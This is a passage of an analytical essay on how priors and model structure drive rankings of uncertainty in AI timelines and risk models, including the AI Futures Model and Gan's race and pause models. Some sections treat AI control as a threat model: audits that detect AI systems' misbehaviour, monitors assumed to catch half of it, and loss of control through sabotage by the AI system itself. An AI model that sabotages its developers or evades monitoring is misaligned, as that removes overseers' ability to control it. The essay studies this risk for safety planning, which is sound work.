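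A good reading still doesn't guarantee a good path, because every good path in the ensemble has a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely. EleutherAI proposes retesting old AI systems with new audits to estimate the true rate better. If the misbehaviour found in the same old system rises over successive audits and then levels off, the level at which it settles approximates the true rate. Anthropic's published scores already show newer audits finding more misbehaviour in the same systems, but Johnston sees no sign so far of the scores levelling off. There is therefore still no direct check on the assumption that monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, or on the leakage estimate that depends on it.

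## How a ranking depends on the modeller's priors

When nobody can check an estimate such as EleutherAI's leakage rate, the modeller has to decide by judgement how wide its prior should be. That decision feeds directly into any ranking of drivers. The argument runs as follows:

1. A parameter's share of the variance depends on how strongly the outcome responds to it and on how wide its prior is.
2. In models of advanced AI, the width of many priors is a judgement, because little or no data exists to set it.
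3. Modellers usually give wide priors to parameters they know little about.
4. A ranking of drivers is therefore partly a ranking of the modeller's own ignorance.

In the small example, doubling the width of a parameter's prior quadruples that parameter's contribution to the variance of the margin, even though the equation stays the same.

Modellers admit how much they rely on judgement. The AI Futures Project says in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that data support only some of the model's parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". One parameter in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older forecasting tool, is how much more text a human judge would have to read than an ideal statistical reasoner to tell machine writing from human writing. Epoch AI set this parameter with the help of an internal poll and calls it perhaps the most subjective in the model. Its median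 is 53, and its 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290.

The link between ignorance and wide priors is less dependable, because people can be confident and wrong. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reruns Epoch AI's tool with inputs from a forecasting tournament. Epoch AI had put yearly spending growth at 34% to 91%. The tournament's superforecasters put it at 6% to 11% and its experts at 6% to 20%, so neither group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's. The median date for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2065 with the superforecasters' and 2052 with the experts'. These forecasts are old, but they show how a variance ranking can miss the biggest uncertainty. An analyst using any one set of ranges would have counted only the uncertainty within that set and missed the disagreement between sets, which made up most of the uncertainty about spending.

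A ranking of parameters by how uncertain modellers are about them can help those modellers plan their own research, since it shows what to study next. That benefit does little to justify the ranking when readers take it as a fact about AI, or when a prior is wide only because nobody did a quick search for data.

### One equation, two modellers

Suppose a second modeller accepts the equation and medians of the small example but is surer about leakage and less sure about growth.

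| Parameter | Original standard deviation of the logarithm | Original share of the margin's variance | Second modeller's standard deviation | Second modeller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage L | 1.2 | 81% | 0.4 | 15% |
| Growth G | 0.5 | 14% | 0.9 | 76% |
| Monitoring M | 0.3 | 5% | 0.3 | 8% |

The second modeller's total variance is 0.16 + 0.81 + 0.09 = 1.06, and growth supplies 0.81 of it, so leakage and growth have swapped places in the ranking. The probability of failure rises only from 65% to 69%, because the mean of the margin is still 0.5 and only its standard deviation has changed, from 1.33 to 1.03. The first modeller would tell a funder to study leakage and the second would tell them to study growth, but a reader who saw only the two probabilities would think that the modellers agreed.

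Both modellers would rank monitoring above leakage. Under the second modeller's priors, tripling monitoring lowers the probability of failure from 69% to 28%, while cutting leakage by 10% lowers it only to 65%. No choice of priors can reverse this order, because tripling monitoring lowers the margin about ten times as far as the leakage cut does in every run. It therefore prevents failure in any run where the leakage cut would. The priors affect only how many failures each lever prevents.

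This depends on the levers changing the same quantity by fixed amounts. Suppose instead that control can fail in two independent ways, perhaps theft of an AI system by outsiders and sabotage by the system itself. Theft has a probability of 40% and sabotage 10%, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46%. One lever halves the risk of theft and the other halves the risk of sabotage.

| Lever | Theft 40%, sabotage 10% | Theft 10%, sabotage 40% |
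|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% |
| Halve theft | 28% | 43% |
| Halve sabotage | 43% | 28% |

Swapping the two probabilities changes which lever is better, although the total risk is 46% either way. Two policymakers could agree on the total risk and on what each lever does, and still have good reason to fund different programmes.

In general, the better lever here is the one that acts on the more likely route. If the two probabilities are uncertain and independent, this choice depends only on their means, while a variance ranking also depends on the widths of their ranges. For example, if the probability of theft lies anywhere between 35% and 45% and that of sabotage anywhere between 0% and 20%, sabotage accounts for about 64% of the variance in total risk. Halving the probability of theft still leaves the expected total risk 15 percentage points lower than halving that of sabotage.

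### The AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project both use the group's model, but with different settings, which makes it a good test of how much priors matter. The model follows research at a leading AI company through three stages:

- AI takes over coding, until an "automated coder" can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher.
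- AI improves itself without human researchers. How fast this goes depends largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

The original version estimates when the automated coder will arrive by extending METR's trend in time horizons to a length that the modeller thinks would be enough to replace human coders. It uses the 80% horizon, which requires success in 80% of attempts instead of half. The model then allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for superexponential growth in the horizon, in which each doubling is easier than the one before.

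In the model's published sensitivity analysis, the date of the automated coder is very sensitive to how superexponential the growth is, and also to the current doubling time and the horizon required. The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves as AI systems become more capable. The parameter for how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour can also lengthen this period considerably, probably mostly because its 90% range is so wide, from 2 to about 200.

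METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects to the model's dependence on the growth assumption. Changing that one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value. The 2049 date assumes an exponential trend. Users can also choose a subexponential trend, in which successive doublings get harder, and push the date back further. The 21-year range therefore depends on the slowest trend the analyst chooses to test.

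It also depends on the other settings. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, a plain exponential trend delayed the automated coder by only five years, to 2034. A stripped-down calculation helps to explain why the results differ so much. If nothing but the trend matters,

wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

Suppose the present horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours. For the last column below, also suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

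| Required horizon | Exponential, 4-month doubling | Exponential, 5.5-month doubling | Superexponential, starting at 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 3.4 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 3.7 years | 5.0 years | 3.1 years |
| 3 years | 4.2 years | 5.8 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 years | 5.9 years | 8.1 years | 3.9 years |

The choice between exponential and superexponential growth changes the wait by less than a year if the required horizon is one month, but by more than four years if it is 100 years. In the first release, Kokotajlo's median requirement was three years, while Lifland's was well over a century. This difference probably explains much of why the growth assumption matters less with Kokotajlo's settings.

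Where the required horizon ranks also depends on the range a modeller gives it. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. With exponential growth, moving across that range changes the wait by 3.4 to 4.7 years, depending on the doubling time, which is more than the choice between the two doubling times changes it. If a modeller is sure that the required horizon is between one and three years, it changes the wait by less than nine months, and the doubling time matters more.

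AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, shows how far new settings can move the forecasts.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median doubling time, before and after | 5.5 months, then 4 | 5.5 months, then 4.5 |
| Median date of the automated coder, before and after | late 2029, then mid-2028 | early 2032, then mid-2030 |

Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one, because a newly released model had impressed him. The two forecasts remained about two years apart.

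These medians include adjustments that the modellers make outside the model. In December, Lifland had pushed the model's median back by about a year and a half, mainly to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. This adjustment was about as large as his whole April revision, but no sensitivity analysis of the model's parameters would include it.

The latest update, from August 2026, partly answers METR's objection. The AI Futures Project now also dates the automated coder from company revenue and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Each modeller decides how much weight to give the three methods. In the simplest version of the uplift method,

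wait = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Together they give a wait of 21 months. The alternatives below come from figures in the same update.

| Change from Kokotajlo's medians | Wait |
|---|---|
| Present uplift of 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 44 months |
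| Present uplift of 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from the same company's surveys | 15 months |
| Uplift of 32 needed, the full model's median | 25 months |

The level that counts as an automated coder was one of the main drivers when modellers measured it in time horizons. When they measure it in uplift, it hardly matters, and present uplift ranks first instead. The result depends heavily on the lower bound for present uplift, which comes from a METR study with results between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks these results are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Using 1.2 as the lower bound would cut the longest wait from 44 months to 33.

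### Where priors go wrong unnoticed

Analysts often move every parameter by the same percentage, say 20% either way. Like an elasticity, this method ignores how uncertain each parameter is, so it can't identify which parameters contribute most to the uncertainty in the output, even though equal changes look neutral.

Another mistake is to mix up types of interval. The comparison of forecasting inputs mentioned earlier puts Epoch AI's 80% intervals next to 90% intervals from the tournament. An analyst who reads a 90% interval for a normal quantity as an 80% one overstates the variance by about 65%. In the small example, making this mistake only for growth would raise growth's share under the original priors from 14% to 21%.

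Software limitations can also narrow the ranges an analyst tests. Epoch AI warns that GATE, its model of how AI automation affects the economy, becomes unreliable for some parameter ranges because of errors in the numerical optimisation. An analyst who uses only the settings that solve without such errors may report a low variance share for a parameter only because its extreme values were too hard to compute.

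Modellers who use the same source can also share its errors. Kokotajlo and Lifland both rely on METR's measurements for the doubling time, so an error in those measurements would push both forecasts in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the horizon had seemed to double six times in two years, removing a third of a doubling at the recent end would lengthen the doubling time only slightly, from 4 months to about 4.2.

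In the August update, early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly research taste improves, and they also influenced the estimate of a third modeller, Brendan Halstead. For the doubling time of coding uplift, Kokotajlo partly defers to Lifland and another researcher. The AI Futures Project finds it somewhat encouraging that its methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue give similar dates. But the same few people chose the settings for all three methods, and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views. Lifland also looked at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. The agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent teams would be.

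Modellers can build known connections into the priors, though this also takes judgement. The priors in the AI Futures Model correlate fast progress in coding with fast progress in research taste. In 17% of all simulations with Lifland's settings, improvements in research taste would speed up progress at least as sharply as in the group's older AI 2027 model. Among simulations in which AI surpasses human coders in 2027, the share is 35%, partly because of the assumed correlation. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. He suggests that a later takeoff might be extremely fast because so much computing power would have accumulated by then.

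Rescaling a parameter can also unintentionally change its prior. METR's simpler model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. The date at which AI automates 99% of AI research depends most on two of the eight, the diminishing returns to software research and the slowness of automation. METR writes slowness as 1/v, where software must become e^(1/v) times as efficient for automation to rise from 50% to 73% of tasks. METR gives 1/v a range of 1.5 to 4.2.

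An equally sensible modeller might set a range for v, the speed of automation, with the same end points of 0.24 and 0.67. METR finds that slow automation pushes the median date to 2036 or later only if 1/v is above 3.6. If values are spread evenly over 1/v, 22% of draws are above that level, compared with only 9% if they are spread evenly over v. The shares differ because a distribution that is uniform over v is not uniform over 1/v. METR uses triangular distributions, which put less weight on the extremes, but the same problem arises.

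### Testing a ranking against other priors

The most direct remedy is to repeat the ranking with priors from several people who disagree and publish the results side by side. Averaging them would hide the disagreement. If half of the runs in the small example used the original priors and half used the second modeller's, leakage would explain 56% of the variance and growth 37%, which is far from what either modeller believes.

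Repeating the ranking doesn't always take new runs. The analyst can keep the existing ensemble and give each run a weight:

weight = probability density of its settings under the new priors / density under the old priors.

In the small example's first ensemble, one run has L = 0.6, G = 1.2 and M = 0.9, and another has L = 3, G = 0.8 and M = 1.1. Under the second modeller's priors, the first run gets a weight of about 0.10 and the second about 0.66. The first run's weight is lower mainly because the second modeller thinks leakage as low as 0.6 is very unlikely. Weighted counts and averages then replace the ordinary ones.

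Reweighting works well for narrowing priors but badly for widening them much. The original ensemble contains few runs with very high or very low growth, and the second modeller's priors would give those runs enormous weights. The variance of the weights is infinite here, so the estimates could be unstable even with a large ensemble. It is better to start with the widest prior that anyone proposes for each parameter, which here means standard deviations of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3. By a standard approximation, 1,000 such runs are then about as informative as 720 fresh runs under the original priors, or about 460 under the second modeller's.

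Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, automate the choice of alternative priors, which the analyst would otherwise have to think of. Their method divides the parameter space into boxes, each containing at least 50 runs in their examples. For each box, it calculates whether giving those runs more weight would raise or lower a chosen total-effect index. It then shifts weight between the boxes to change that index the most, and recalculates all the indices without running the model again. If the shift makes the sampling error too large, the method rejects it and tries a smaller one.

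The analyst compares the new indices with the original ones. If all the indices shrink but keep their relative sizes, the ranking is sound even though the percentages aren't. If two parameters change places, the analyst shouldn't claim to know which matters more. A parameter whose index stays near zero throughout is probably safe to ignore.

Hart and Gremaud shifted the assumed input distributions in the Lorenz system, a simple model of air circulation with six uncertain inputs. Two inputs were clearly the most influential, but it was uncertain exactly how much each contributed and which mattered more. One of the starting conditions had little influence under any of the shifts.

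Hart and Gremaud then gave that starting condition a lopsided prior, and the whole ranking appeared robust in the test. This result was misleading because the algorithm had never divided the runs by that input, and the low probability at one end of the input's range limited how far any weight could move. They had to divide the boxes further to allow larger shifts. Their *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) adapts the method to change each input's own distribution instead of the joint distribution of all the inputs.

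Both versions only reweight existing runs, so neither can test values outside the original ranges. Neither would have shown Epoch AI that superforecasters expected spending to grow more slowly than anything in its 80% interval, unless the ensemble already included enough of those low values. People often disagree about the ends of the ranges in models of advanced AI, so the automated test is a useful addition to other people's priors but can't replace them.

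The easiest remedy is to print each parameter's range and source next to its rank, along with the change that would alter the order. In the small example, leakage stays the main driver of the margin unless the standard deviation for growth rises from 0.5 to above 1.2. Readers can then judge whether they are that unsure about growth. METR does part of this by noting that David Rein, a colleague, would use a range of 2.1 to 4.2 for the slowness of automation instead of 1.5 to 4.2. If the date responds roughly in proportion to slowness, Rein's narrower range would cut that parameter's contribution to the variance by about 40% and make the forecast later.

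## What a model's structure decides before any parameter is varied

Trying other people's priors changes a model's inputs but not its equations, which also contain judgements. A structural assumption is a choice built into the equations that no parameter setting can undo, such as which actors exist, which quantities affect one another, or what shape a trend follows. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether those choices are right. A parameter ensemble can't measure it, because every run uses the same equations.

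The invented model of leakage, growth and monitoring, for example, has only one developer. Suppose there is a second developer abroad, with its own leakage, growth and monitoring drawn from the same priors, and that losing control in either place is a disaster for everyone. The probability of failure rises from 65% to 87%, because both developers now have to keep control. Tripling monitoring at home lowers that probability by only 11 percentage points, to 76%, compared with 32 points in the original model. None of the original model's runs would include the foreign developer, however wide its priors were.

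### A growth curve with a built-in end date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released a timelines model to accompany its AI 2027 story. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend in 80% time horizons. It gives a 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June, the pseudonymous physicist titotal objected that this curve reaches an infinite horizon at about the same date wherever it starts.

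Let T be the length of the first doubling and d the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one. Then n doublings take

T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take only T / (1 − d). The original model had a median T of 4.5 months and set d at 0.9, which gives 45 months, or January 2029 if the count begins in April 2025. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this limit, so an AI system that could only do tasks that take humans 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that could do 15-minute tasks.

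A superhuman coder needs only a finite horizon, so its arrival date depends slightly on the starting point. The table uses a required horizon of ten working years of 2,000 hours each and omits the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential growth | Superexponential, first doubling always 4.5 months | Superexponential, whole curve shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
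| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 91 months | 40 months | 60 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months | 162 years |

Starting at a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds more than 13 years to the forecast under exponential growth, but only eight months under superexponential growth with the same first doubling time. The objection is therefore exactly right about the infinite horizon and nearly right about the superhuman coder.

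In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives its views as of December 2025, the AI Futures Project confirms the formula but argues against changing the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI systems become more capable, a less capable system should also have a longer present doubling time. The whole curve then shifts to a later date, as in the last column of the table, and the starting horizon matters a great deal.

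This is a good answer to a question about a world with weaker AI, but it doesn't deal with measurement error. If METR had measured the doubling time correctly but overstated every horizon by a factor of 15, the present doubling time would still be 4.5 months, so the third column would apply. This large error in the model's main source of data would move the forecast by less than three months.

A one-at-a-time table would therefore show the starting horizon having almost no effect, which a reader could mistake for evidence of a robust forecast. When an input that ought to matter has almost no effect, the analyst should check whether the equations are the reason. In this model, the forecast depends heavily on d. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the limit to 90 months, and at 1 there is no limit. An ensemble that keeps d at 0.9 in every superexponential run can't show this dependence.

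Giving d a prior helps but doesn't settle whether d should be constant. Lifland later estimated d by intuition, without looking at what his answers implied for the forecast. Comparing hour-long tasks with week-long ones gave him a d of about 0.93, while comparing week-long tasks with year-long ones gave about 0.7. Applied to the whole curve with a first doubling of 4.5 months, these values give limits of 64 and 15 months. He didn't intend either value for the whole curve, and the gap between them suggests doublings get easier at an uneven rate. He tried other formulas, found none that was both better and similarly simple, and kept the original one with a median d of 0.92.

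The AI Futures Project still defends superexponential growth and now says it should have given that possibility more than 45% weight. Its main argument is that METR measures a task by how long people need to do it, so an AI system that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of computing power, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. This supports a curve that reaches infinity, but it doesn't establish when the curve does so or whether the acceleration starts with tasks of an hour or a year.

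The model also contained a bug in its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Every run included the bug, so more draws from the priors would not have exposed it. titotal ran the model backwards and found that it matched the past poorly, which the group attributes largely to the bug. Fixing the bug moved the median date by nine months. With all the corrections that titotal, another critic and the group proposed, Lifland's median for this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group then replaced the model with the AI Futures Model of December 2025.

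Running a model backwards is a useful test of its structure, but more than one structure usually passes. The AI Futures Project agrees with titotal that many different curves fit the existing horizon data and lead to different forecasts.

### Gan's hazard equation

Structure matters even more when the outcome is a catastrophe, because there is no past series to compare with the model. In Gan's race model, capability F runs from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard, or chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't yet happened, is

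λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the danger of using AI systems of a given capability, so it adds up with every month spent at that level. The second term is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties nobody yet knows, so it adds up with every increase in capability. S is safety knowledge, which grows over time and reduces both dangers. Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

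An earlier scenario, a worked example by the AI Futures Project, gives a 75% risk for an 18-month takeoff at full speed. Gan adopted this figure, which requires an H of 1.386. The scenario also provides a second target, a risk of about 40% under a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

Gan's model has no assessors, so Gan applies the 40% to a 12-month pause in which safety research continues and computing power stops growing. The rate of safety learning that fits is 0.086 a month. A year of it multiplies all later hazard by 0.356, and the pause itself adds a hazard of 0.018, so

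H = 0.018 + 0.356 × 1.386 = 0.511,

which corresponds to a risk of 40%.

Like the 75%, the benefit of a year's delay is therefore an input and not a finding. The form of the equation also means that lessons from weak AI systems never go out of date, because e^(−S) multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same equation to study competing companies and reports that, without safety learning, slowing down increases the risk at every pace of research because it only prolongs exposure to the danger.

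### Adding a rival

In the version with one country, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% by slowing development just enough to keep the hazard below a cap. Gan then adds a second country that starts six months behind, learns from the leader's discoveries and keeps racing. In this version, putting the leader under the ceiling raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% with no restrictions to 97%.

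The ceiling still reduces the danger from the leader's own AI, whose contribution to the global probability falls from 67 to 49 percentage points. But it slows the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, when AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower can then almost catch up and spend longer at high capability with less safety knowledge, so its contribution rises from 13 to 47 points. A rule that makes researchers use AI models from some months earlier has the same problem, lowering the risk to 68% with one country but raising it to 87% with two.

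The rival also undermines the policy that is best for a country on its own. If the leader's companies follow a common rule and spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, the domestic risk falls to 6%, but at that pace the foreign rival overtakes them after about 14 months.

The two-country model also needs a structural assumption about when the danger ends. In Gan's baseline, the danger ends for both countries when the first completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to protect everyone. Gan calls this "a substantive termination assumption, not a result of the model", and also reports results in which each country remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff.

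| Leader's policy while the follower races | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both takeoffs run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power on capability research, 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% on capability research, 25% on safety | 67% | 67% |

The pause is the best of the five policies under the baseline assumption, but under the alternative it is worse than both policies that slow research throughout. The slowest policy, in the last row, has the same risk in both columns because the two countries finish at almost the same time. An ensemble that used only the baseline rule would strongly favour the pause, and widening its priors would not show how much that result depends on the rule.

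### How long a pause agreement can last

Gan also asks how long both countries would keep to an agreed 36-month pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it catches up with the paused leader. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts with the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year in and 5.7 months if it starts two years in. Gan treats this time as the window, w, in which the leader must discover the cheating and restart.

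If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, the chance of missing the cheating throughout the window is e^(−mw). In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which requires m to be at least 0.383 / w. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and no country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months long. It falls to that length at month 18.9, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

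Gan also varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Case | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of every 6 | 10.9 |
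| Leader would gain 60% of control in a race instead of 50% | 2.9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | never |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the game stops applying after month 31.8, because the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up. Matched safety research lowers the assumed risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and increases what both countries will pay for monitoring.

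The table suggests that negotiators should care a lot about monitoring costs, but the dates also depend on assumptions that are the same in every row. The payoffs assume a 10% risk of catastrophe if both countries cooperate and 40% if both race. Gan chose these figures separately from the hazard equation, which gives 2.3% for the full pause and 80% for the race. With the equation's figures, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart isn't credible.

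The game also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In the underlying model, a follower that cheats from the start and goes unanswered for 36 months overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes its takeoff first, at month 39.6. If finishing takeoff first is what matters, the follower wouldn't win by cheating, and its shrinking window would no longer set a deadline for the agreement.

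### Results that hardly move

In the last row of the table, doubling the length of the takeoff moves the deadline by less than a week, but this is mostly because Gan kept the quantities that determine the deadline nearly the same. For the slower takeoff, Gan refitted the follower so that it again started six months behind and needed 12 months to catch up, and left the payoffs and monitoring cost unchanged. Other results did change, such as the probability of catastrophe with a full 36-month pause, which rose from 2.3% to 10.3%.

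The paper on companies has an even more misleading steady result. Gan asks why three competing companies would race through an 18-month takeoff with a 75% risk when a common rule would lower the risk to 6%. One cause is the contest for a commercial prize, which rewards arriving first. The other is that each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. Removing the contest before the other cause closes 91% of the gap in risk.

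Gan then varies how fast the companies race, how the danger divides between using AI systems and training stronger ones, and how large the prize is. These changes affect the contest's share of the gap far less than the order in which the two causes are removed. When the contest is removed first, its share stays between 86% and 92%, which makes it appear to be the main cause whatever the assumptions. When it is removed second, it closes only 39% of the gap, and its average over the two orders is 65%. That average also depends on the risk level. It falls to 44% when Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, and the other cause becomes the larger one.

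Some settings have no solution. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value for the sensitivity to arrival dates makes the companies choose the research pace that Gan assumes. But Gan cites AI Futures Model medians of 9 to 18 months for the takeoff's length, so discarding the settings without a solution would exclude a plausible part of the range, as it would in Epoch AI's GATE model.

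### Comparing models with different structures

The easiest way to test a structural assumption is to build a switch into the model and run the whole ensemble with each setting. Gan's rule for when the danger ends and EleutherAI's rerun with fluctuating instead of constant leakage are both examples. Readers can sometimes add a switch themselves. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a run of the AI 2027 code with the probability of superexponential growth set to about zero, made because the curve looked suspicious.

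A switch can sometimes be replaced by an ordinary parameter. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if d is 1 and subexponential if d is above 1, so a single prior on d can cover all three, but only for curves in which d stays constant. Without such a parameter, each two-way switch doubles the number of ensembles. Three switches need eight ensembles, or 40,000 runs at 5,000 runs each, which is easy for a fast model and may be impossible for a slow one.

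As with rival priors, the analyst should report each structure's results side by side instead of averaging them. With even odds on Gan's two rules for when the danger ends, the average risk is 61.5% for the pause, 63.5% for the policy with 5% of computing power on capability research and 67% for the slowest policy. These averages are similar, but the pause's risk is 38 percentage points lower than the slowest policy's if the first arrival ends the danger and 27 points higher under the other rule. With separate results, readers can apply their own odds. Among the five policies in the table, the pause has the lowest expected risk if the chance that the first arrival ends the danger is above about 42%, and the slowest policy has the lowest below that.

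Switches test only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of, so it also helps to compare models that different people built from scratch. The moratorium game by Roussel and colleagues has no monitoring and no growth in computing power during a pause, so it can't produce a deadline like Gan's. But both this game and Gan's include cases in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are each stable. This gives some support to the claim that even an agreement that would benefit both sides depends on what each expects the other to do.

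The objection already raised about Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, that a shared source means shared errors, applies to much of this work too. Gan's two papers use the same takeoff model and hazard equation. The AI Futures Project supplied the risk levels and takeoff length for both, as well as the follower's lag and catch-up time. The AI Futures Project in turn says that Davidson's takeoff model inspired many of its own modelling choices. If n models have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then averaging them is as informative as averaging

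n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent models. With a correlation of 0.8, four models are worth only about 1.2. Nobody knows the real correlation between these models, but agreement between them clearly deserves much less weight than their number suggests.

The objection is weaker when models disagree, because shared inputs make it easier to find the cause. Gan's one-country and two-country models use the same hazard equation and targets. The risk under a monthly ceiling is 65% in one and 97% in the other, and the difference comes from adding a rival country. If two unrelated teams had published those figures, readers couldn't tell whether the teams disagreed about rivalry or about how dangerous AI is.

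Showing that a conclusion is robust is harder than it looks, because it requires models whose inputs come from different sources. Gan's lower risk level of 25% comes from a separate group of forecasters, Samotsvety Forecasting. But to refit the model, Gan needed a new risk for the safety-case regime, and chose 10% so that the regime would cut the cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before. The estimated benefit of safety research in that check therefore still comes from the AI Futures Project's original judgement.

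## Using a ranking to decide

A regulator choosing between levers needs more than a ranking, even one that stays the same under other people's priors and other model structures. The regulator also needs to know how far each lever can be moved, what moving it costs, who pays and what else it changes.

### The net gain of a lever

The expected net gain of a lever combines these considerations in one figure:

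net gain = harm from failure × fall in the probability of failure − cost − expected harm from side effects.

Suppose that losing control in the small example does 100 units of harm and that tripling monitoring, M, costs 10 in the same units. Tripling M lowers the probability of failure from 64.6% to 32.7%, which avoids 31.9 units of expected harm, for a net gain of 21.9. Cutting leakage by 10% avoids only 3.0 units, but it is still worth doing if it costs less than 3.0. At a cost of 0.5, it would avoid more harm per unit spent than tripling M, so it could be the one to fund first despite its smaller effect.

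The figure of 100 is made up, and there is no agreed way to weigh the loss of human control against an audit budget. But tripling M is worthwhile whenever failure does more than about 31 units of harm, so the decision doesn't require an exact figure.

How far to move a lever depends on how its cost grows. The table assumes that monitoring starts at 1 and that each extra unit costs 5.

| Monitoring | Probability of failure | Cost | Net gain |
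|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 65% | 0 | 0 |
| Three times as much | 33% | 10 | 22 |
| Five times as much | 20% | 20 | 24 |
| Nine times as much | 10% | 40 | 14 |

Someone who ranked these options by remaining risk would choose the last one, although it gains less than either of the two smaller increases.

The net gain also depends on whose harm the analyst counts. If a company paid for tripled monitoring itself but counted only a third of the harm, as the companies in Gan's three-way race do, its net gain would be 10.6 − 10 = 0.6, and a slightly higher price would deter it. Counting everyone's harm, the net gain is 21.9, which is a reason for a regulator to require the measure or help pay for it.

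Side effects can reverse the result. EleutherAI's model, for example, leaves out false alarms. If tripled monitoring blocked useful work worth 15 units, the net gain would fall to 6.9, and if it blocked work worth 25 units, the regulator would do better to leave monitoring unchanged.

### What a fact is worth to a decision

The same quantities show whether to study a parameter before acting. Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, proposed this as a measure of sensitivity for medical decisions. For a parameter X,

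value of information = average, over all values of X, of the best expected result given X − best expected result without knowing X.

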